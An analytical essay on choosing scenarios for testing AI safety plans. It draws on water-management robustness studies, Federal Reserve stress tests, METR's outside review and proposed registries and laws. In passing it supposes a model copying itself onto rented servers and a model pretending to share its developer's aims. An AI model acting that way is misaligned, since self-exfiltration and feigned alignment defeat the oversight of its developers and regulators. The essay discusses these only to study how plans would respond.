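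They generated 40 combinations of conditions, such as wind, population and aircraft technology, and ran each plan 50 times on every combination, with a different random path for demand each time. The adaptive plan had a narrower range of outcomes on most measures. For example, the area affected by serious noise after 30 years ranged from 6.7 to 37.8 square kilometres, compared with 2.4 to 44.2 under the fixed plan. But in its worst run the adaptive plan turned away about 950,000 flights over the period, against 540,000 for the fixed plan, because the noise triggers limited traffic. On a combined score, the adaptive plan avoided the worst outcomes, but its best outcomes were slightly worse than the fixed plan's.

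McPhail and colleagues report that in a 2012 version of the study, the adaptive plan did better over a wide range of future demand, but the fixed plan did better over a narrow range. This is probably because a plan built around a forecast works well when the forecast is roughly right, while an adaptive plan still has to wait for its triggers and then for construction. McPhail and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2019 simulation of business decisions, in which the best of four approaches depended on how wide a range of conditions the firms faced.

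This matters for AI because most safety plans are adaptive, meaning that triggers determine when safeguards are added. If a developer tests such a plan only against futures close to its own forecast, the triggers may seem to cause needless delay. The test would then favour a fixed schedule of safeguards, which could fail badly if progress were much faster than expected.

Even the "wide" range at Schiphol depended on a choice about how to model extreme changes in demand. Kwakkel and colleagues fitted three statistical distributions to growth at the world's 30 busiest airports between 2000 and 2008. The one that fitted best also produced the most extreme shocks. They rejected it because it could make demand fall by more than 100%, which is impossible, and used one that fitted almost as well. That was reasonable, but it also removed some large shocks that were possible.

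The comparison was somewhat unfair to the fixed plan, since real managers would change it if demand collapsed. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that such changes often follow lengthy negotiations. They also left out costs, though they argue that including them would have favored the adaptive plan in futures where the runway wasn't needed.

### Using scenarios to design plans

In the Lake Problem, the plans already existed when McPhail and colleagues changed the scenarios. Scenarios can have more influence when planners use them to design the plans.

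In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* (2022), Geressu, Siderius and colleagues used an algorithm to search for robust ways to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. They repeated the search with different groups of climate scenarios, and the resulting designs differed in important ways. Many robustness metrics are sensitive to futures in which the system does badly, so a few unfavourable climate scenarios can shape the whole design. Geressu and colleagues think this matters most when the people involved trust different climate models. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if its staff were split over whether a tenfold capability jump was realistic.

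Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, varied the scenarios, the robustness metric and the design method together. For a proposed dam on the Adelaide River in northern Australia and the operation of Lake Como in Italy, they compared a set of similar futures for the 2030s with a much more varied set for the 2080s. They designed plans either by finding the best plans for each future separately and then picking the most robust, or by having the algorithm maximise robustness across all the futures from the start.

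Both methods led to plans that performed about equally well when the futures were similar, but the results diverged more when the futures varied. Maximising robustness directly generally gave more consistent performance, though at Lake Como it worsened water shortages downstream while improving flood control. Huang and colleagues warn that a few extreme scenarios can have too much influence on this method. They did not measure how often the ranking of plans changed, so their results don't contradict those from the Lake Problem. The results do suggest that the choice of scenarios matters more when the futures differ widely, as they do for AI.

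The worst result came from a bad combination of metric and method. When the algorithm minimised undesirable deviations for the Australian dam, it found plans under which the reservoir failed to meet demand nearly all the time. The metric counts only how far a plan falls below its own median, so a plan that fails equally in every future gets an almost perfect score. A developer could make the same mistake by rewarding a plan for consistency. A plan that exposed the public to an unprotected model for 60 days in every scenario would be perfectly consistent despite being useless.

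### How often metrics agree

Planners can choose both the scenarios and the metric, so it helps to know how much the metric matters when the scenarios stay the same. McPhail and colleagues (2018) measured how often two metrics ranked a pair of plans in the same order. Their cases were Adelaide's water supply (72 plans and 125 scenarios), Lake Como (19 plans and 28 scenarios) and the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands (11 plans and 3,000 scenarios).

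| Pair of metrics | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and plain average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and plain average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Plain average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

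The metrics that AI developers are most likely to use, in the top three rows, usually agreed. The exception was maximin in Adelaide, where many plans had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them equal. The other metrics could still distinguish between them.

McPhail and colleagues explain the agreement by noting that if one plan beats another in every scenario, any metric based on the level of performance will rank it higher. Metrics disagree when each plan does better in some scenarios, and they disagree most when one metric is based on the good scenarios and the other on the bad ones. Peakedness does not measure how good the results are, so its disagreement with the average is no reason to distrust the average.

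### Scores against a pass mark

A poor choice of scenarios may not change how safety plans rank against each other, but it can change whether a plan meets a safety commitment, which is judged pass or fail. If a developer promises to keep exposure within 30 days, a plan that allows 45 days fails even if it is the best in the industry.

In *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021) show that scores can be unreliable even when nobody has tried to influence them. They used the lake case again and drew five sets of 20 scenarios from the same ranges by the same random method. The scores typically differed by about 30% between sets, but the order of the plans was again fairly stable, with tau between about 0.7 and 1.

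They calculated the difference between two scores, a and b, as:

difference = |a − b| ÷ average of a and b

A difference of 30% could therefore mean that a plan scored 57.5 with one set of scenarios and 42.5 with another. If the pass mark were 50, the plan would pass with the first set and fail with the second. Even a 10% difference could matter if a plan had to work in 90% of scenarios, because it might work in 95% of one set and 86% of another.

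When McPhail and colleagues increased each set to 100 scenarios, most of the scores moved much closer together, although two of the sets still disagreed. Larger sets are therefore an easy way to reduce disagreement caused by chance differences in which scenarios were drawn. They don't help when all the sets come from the same incomplete range. A developer that never considers theft of its model will get a steady, precise score that doesn't account for theft, however many scenarios it runs.

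### An example with three safety plans

To see how these effects combine, suppose a developer is choosing between three plans. The light plan has few requirements and allows quick releases. The strict plan imposes heavy safeguards and long delays from the start. The adaptive plan starts out fairly light and tightens if its triggers are met. Experts score each plan out of 100 in each of four scenarios, counting both safety and the drawbacks of delay.

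| Plan | Steady progress | Capability jump | Model theft | Rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90 | 20 | 60 | 75 |
| Strict | 55 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Adaptive | 75 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

No plan is best in every scenario, so the choice depends on the decision rule. The next table shows the results under maximin, minimax regret and two sets of probabilities. An optimist gives steady progress a 70% chance and each of the other three scenarios 10%. A pessimist gives steady progress 30%, a jump 50% and the other two 10% each.

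| Rule | Light | Strict | Adaptive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (maximin) | 20 | 45 | 40 | Strict |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 30 | 35 | 15 | Adaptive |
| Expected score, optimist | 78.5 | 53.5 | 70 | Light |
| Expected score, pessimist | 50.5 | 51.5 | 56 | Adaptive |

The same scores can justify any of the three plans, but the optimist and the pessimist can check whether their disagreement changes the choice. If theft and a rival's lead keep their 10% chances, the light plan has the highest expected score when the chance of a jump is below about 34%, the adaptive plan when it is between there and 65%, and the strict plan when it is above 65%. Two people who put the chance at 40% and 60% would therefore choose the same plan.

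A vulnerability search treats the scores differently. With a pass mark of 50, every plan passes three of the four scenarios, so counting passes produces a three-way tie. The failures are more informative:

- The light plan falls 30 points short in the jump.
- The strict plan falls 5 points short when a rival is ahead.
- The adaptive plan falls 10 points short in the jump.

The developer can now try to repair one of the three flawed plans. Suppose it builds some safeguards in advance, which raises the adaptive plan's score in the jump from 40 to 50 but lowers its score under steady progress from 75 to 70. The repaired plan passes all four scenarios. Its worst score is now 50, so it beats the strict plan under maximin as well as under minimax regret, and the two cautious rules agree. The optimist still prefers the light plan, because the repair doesn't change how likely they think trouble is.

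### Removing one scenario

Suppose somebody removes the capability jump from the original test because it seems too far-fetched. The light plan, which had the worst failure, now passes every remaining scenario. The maximin choice changes from the strict plan to the adaptive one, whose worst score is now 65, and the minimax regret choice changes from the adaptive plan to the light one. The maximin ranking changes from strict, adaptive, light to adaptive, light, strict, which gives a tau of −0.33. The rankings in the lake example were much more stable.

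Developers could check for this by removing one scenario at a time. The table shows the results for the original plans, with the scenarios weighted equally instead of by estimated probability.

| Scenarios used | Maximin | Minimax regret | Plain average | Plans that pass every scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Strict | Adaptive | Adaptive | None |
| Without steady progress | Strict | Adaptive | Adaptive | None |
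| Without the jump | Adaptive | Light | Light | Light and adaptive |
| Without theft | Strict | Adaptive | Light and adaptive tie | None |
| Without the rival | Strict | Adaptive | Adaptive | Strict |

Only the jump scenario changes the choice under all three rules. The theft scenario barely affects the decision, although the developer might still want it on the list in case somebody proposes a plan that handles theft badly. The rival scenario never changes which plan comes first, but it determines whether the strict plan passes, so it would matter more to a regulator than to a developer comparing drafts.

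Adding scenarios can also change the result. If the developer split steady progress into two similar versions with the same scores, the light plan's plain average would rise from 61.25 to 67 and the adaptive plan's from 62.5 to 65, putting the light plan ahead. Duplicates don't affect maximin or minimax regret, which depend only on each plan's worst score or largest regret. But a single severe scenario can change the result under either rule, and its exact severity matters. If the jump were slightly milder, so that the adaptive plan scored 46 instead of 40, the adaptive plan would beat the strict plan under maximin. People who agree to include a jump therefore still have to agree on its size.

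## Who should choose the scenarios?

AI developers, rivals and attackers respond to the choice of scenarios, whereas the weather doesn't change when engineers publish the rainfall a dam must withstand. A developer that chooses its own tests can leave out those it would fail. If someone else chooses the tests but the developer learns them in advance, it can prepare for those and little else. An attacker who reads the list can look for what is missing from it.

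### What a clean record is worth

If a developer's plan would fail three of ten credible scenarios, an outsider who picked six at random would have only a 1 in 30 chance of missing all three. Passing six randomly chosen scenarios would therefore be strong evidence that a plan was sound. But a developer that knew where its plan was weak could always pick six that the plan would pass. Someone who saw only the results couldn't tell which way the scenarios had been chosen.

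A developer that chooses its own scenarios can choose badly without being dishonest. Its staff tend to write up the dangers they have worked on, which are also the ones they have safeguards for. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that publishes two failures looks more dangerous than a rival that ran milder tests and published none. Dario Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

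If a regulator chooses the scenarios instead, it has to decide whether to announce them in advance. Suppose there are 20 credible threats and the developer can afford to prepare for five. If the regulator announces which five it will test, the developer can score 100% while being ready for only a quarter of the threats. If the regulator picks five at random and keeps them secret, the developer will score about 25% on average, which matches how prepared it is. But announcing the tests has an advantage if those five threats are the worst ones, because the developer then spends its money where it does the most good. Bank regulators have debated this trade-off for years.

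### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

Under a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the US central bank tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes a "severely adverse" scenario, which gives quarterly figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and other variables. It tests all the banks against the same recession, and also tests those with large trading businesses against a sudden market shock.

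A published guide limits how mild the Fed's scenario can be. Unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, but if that would leave it below 10%, the Fed sets the peak at 10% or higher. A rise of three points is therefore enough when unemployment starts at 8%, but it has to rise by at least six when it starts at 4%. This makes the test harsher when the economy is strong and banks may be growing careless. A similar rule for AI could require every plan to face at least a threefold capability jump, however smooth recent progress had been.

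The Fed puts each bank's data through its own models and, as the Federal Reserve notes, uses the results in part to set how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is the funding that absorbs losses, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The extra amount a bank needs because of the test is:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

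The buffer is never less than 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its dividends come to 0.8%, its buffer is 3.8%. A bad result makes the bank hold more capital but doesn't close it down.

### Research on predictable tests

Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the results of four rounds of these tests in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015). For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Some correlation is natural because a bank's loans don't change much in a year, but Glasserman and Tangirala argued that the tests had become less informative and that more varied scenarios would reveal more. The Fed had not published its full models at the time, so secrecy alone was not enough to make the results hard to predict.

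The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that back a large share of American mortgages, wrote its stress test into a published rule. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the test's house-price scenario was too mild. Both companies still met the requirement shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The test failed at least as much because it was out of date as because it was public, though publishing a model as a formal rule also makes it slower to change.

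Secrecy has a drawback too. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show that a bank that can't tell how the regulator will treat an investment may avoid it, even if it would benefit society. An AI developer might similarly decide not to build an unusual safeguard if it didn't know whether the safeguard would count in the test.

### The Fed's move towards openness

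The Fed began to open up its stress tests in October 2025 with two proposals, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). One covered the models and disclosure rules, and the other covered the 2026 scenarios. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered. It would publish the models and scenarios for comment every year.

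The Fed finalized the 2026 scenarios in February with few changes from the October version. According to Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Hypothetical Scenarios For Its Annual Stress Test* (2026), it also froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. The 2026 test therefore could not raise any bank's buffer.

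The largest banks had wanted more openness for years. Hintze (2026) traces the proposals to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs complained that the Fed's opaque models gave volatile results. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, raising the capital requirement by one percentage point adds $5 billion, so it is reasonable for the bank to want to check the calculation. Outside experts might also find mistakes that the Fed had missed.

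Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the October proposals. Critics of disclosure fear that a bank that knew the models' equations could move into assets whose losses the models underestimate. If many banks did this, the test would have helped to expose them all to the same error. Annual consultation could also slow the Fed's response to new dangers.

The arguments for publishing and for secrecy are both stronger for AI. The models behind AI scenarios are much cruder than the Fed's, so they need outside criticism more, but thieves and weapon-makers could also read whatever is published. A regulator could publish its rules for writing scenarios and the scenarios from earlier rounds, and keep the details of the current scenarios secret until developers have submitted their plans.

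### Reverse stress testing

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts from its own failure and describes what would cause it, rather than checking whether it would survive a scenario somebody has chosen. Britain's financial regulator has required many banks and insurers to do this since 2010. The firm first identifies the point at which its business would no longer be viable, which may come before it runs out of money if customers and lenders lose confidence. It then works back to the events that could bring it to that point, judges how plausible they are, and takes action if the risk is too high.

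This avoids part of the selection problem, because the firm can't satisfy the regulator with a list of tests it would pass. But the firm can still pick failures so extreme that nobody would expect it to prepare for them; for example, a bank might describe a nuclear war.

The regulator could ask a developer for the mildest conditions under which its safety plan would leave an unprotected model on sale for a month. Suppose the safeguards will be ready in 12 months, and the developer answers that its plan would fail if the dangerous ability arrived in 6 months and its evaluations missed it for 3. Using the exposure formula from earlier, a reviewer could reply that the plan would also fail if the ability arrived in 11 months and the evaluations missed it for one. The developer would then have to explain why it had overlooked a much more likely failure.

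The answers would also show people how to defeat the developer's safeguards, so the regulator would have to keep most of them confidential. A firm can describe only the failures its staff can imagine, so Anthropic probably would not have described its unfiltered contractor platforms.

### The developer chooses and an outsider reviews

Developers now choose most of their own scenarios. The EU Code requires scenarios but doesn't specify how to select them. METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report shows what an outsider can add. METR, which saw some non-public material, found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no" in the staff survey behind its rating of the risk as very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that rating based on the original report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own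 evaluations.

METR, an outsider, also identified a scenario missing from Anthropic's argument, in which AI greatly accelerates AI research before it can automate all of it. Events then moved towards that scenario. By November, METR was estimating that Anthropic's models were improving at almost twice the earlier pace, although the company still employed human researchers.

The review's effect is harder to determine. METR published a second version based on the revisions it expected Anthropic to make, and left the original up for comparison. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research and its rules on review and redaction, but possibly for other reasons.

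The best argument for this arrangement is that scenario writers need to know things that developers can't safely publish. Evaluators also need expertise, for instance to recognise when a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

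The main weakness is that the reviewer starts from the developer's list and depends on the developer for access. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals from June, warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that an industry fund pay them. Neither step would make a company act on the evaluators' findings. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does such evaluations, warns that they may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. When METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, no rule required the company to do anything about it.

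An easy improvement would be to let the reviewer add two or three scenarios the developer had not seen and publish whether the plan passed.

### A public library of scenarios

Mengesha's proposal for a Scenario Response Registry would move the choice of scenarios from developers to an independent technical panel with rotating members. A public authority would maintain the registry. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a response to every scenario that concerned them. They would state what sign would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

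The strongest reason for doing this is that plans can fail in combination. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer's plan relies on the cloud company to shut the servers down, the cloud company's plan relies on a government order, and the agency's plan relies on the developer to take the lead. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but nobody would act. The authority would see this when comparing the plans, but a reviewer of any one plan probably wouldn't.

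Mengesha suggests making the library widely available but restricting access to the responses, which would protect most secrets. Good filings might earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would work only if people could agree that the trigger had been met, and they could not agree on whether Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration had been.

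The registry's main weakness is that it tests what organisations write down. Mengesha acknowledges that they may file detailed responses they can't carry out or don't intend to, and that filed plans may create false confidence. Regular tabletop exercises would help expose plans that organisations can't or won't carry out, and Mengesha includes these exercises in the smallest version of the registry worth building. Companies might also press the panel to narrow the list of threats, while officials might want to widen it to gain powers.

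Small firms could struggle with the paperwork. If a library had 50 scenarios and each took two days to answer, the work would occupy one person for about five months, which would strain a company with ten staff far more than a large developer. The panel could reduce the burden by asking small firms to answer only a few scenarios.

### Assessment required by law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they started developing a model or tried to use one internally. A federal agency or a licensed organisation would check the work, and auditors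 would stage cyberattacks to try to steal the weights. The government would block models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Of these arrangements, only a law would bind a careless company that refused to take part. It could also require a test at the start of development, when there is still time to build safeguards.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use.

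Anthropic's June framework partly answers the cost objection, because it would apply only to large developers. They would have to use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be less than 2% of revenue for a company that met the revenue threshold, and less than 1% of the research budget for one that met the spending threshold. Amodei's plan would need a similar limit to meet the objection. But exempting small firms would leave a gap, since VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

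Capture could also affect which dangers the law covers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The June framework is broader in one respect than Anthropic's own safety plan, because it includes cyberattacks, which the plan leaves off its core list. However, one of the framework's optional safeguards against overreach would stop the agency from seeking penalties based on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that had found significant danger. If a developer's plan failed a scenario that the agency ran itself, the agency would have no power to respond. That option would leave the important choices about scenarios to developers and their evaluators.

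A government that chooses the scenarios itself will need enough staff to choose them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it had too few staff to finish an evaluation by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute notes that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

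Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A state could then add scenarios that the federal list omitted. That would make it harder for a developer to prepare for only a narrow set of scenarios, but the developer might have to test its safety plan against several overlapping lists.

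### The arrangements compared

The table includes the two banking methods because regulators have used them for years. For the last two rows, it describes proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who sees the scenarios | How often they change | What failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed stress test | The Fed, after public comment | Everyone | Every year | A larger capital buffer |
| Reverse stress test | The firm, starting from its own failure | The firm and its regulator | When the firm reviews its risks | Changes to the business if the risk is too high |
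| Developer with outside review | The developer | The evaluator, and the public after redactions | With each risk report, every three to six months at Anthropic | Public criticism |
| Mengesha's registry | An independent panel | A broad audience, but responses stay restricted | After drills and real incidents | Loss of a bond or benefits, or closer audits |
| Amodei's proposed law | Probably the developer first, then its auditor | Not yet clear | Possibly with each new model | A block on development or release |

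A yearly cycle would be too slow for AI. With time horizons growing about tenfold a year, a scenario written in January could badly understate what an attacker's model could do by December. Over three months, time horizons grow only about 1.8-fold, which a safety margin could cover. But a panel that rewrote its scenarios every three months would have little time for public comment.

The penalty for failure also affects how hard companies will fight over the scenarios. They have a modest reason to lobby for mild scenarios if failure brings only public criticism, but a very strong one if it blocks the release of a model worth billions. The Fed's graded buffer falls between these two penalties. An AI regulator could copy it by requiring a longer wait or stronger security for each scenario a plan fails, and reserve blocking for the worst failures.
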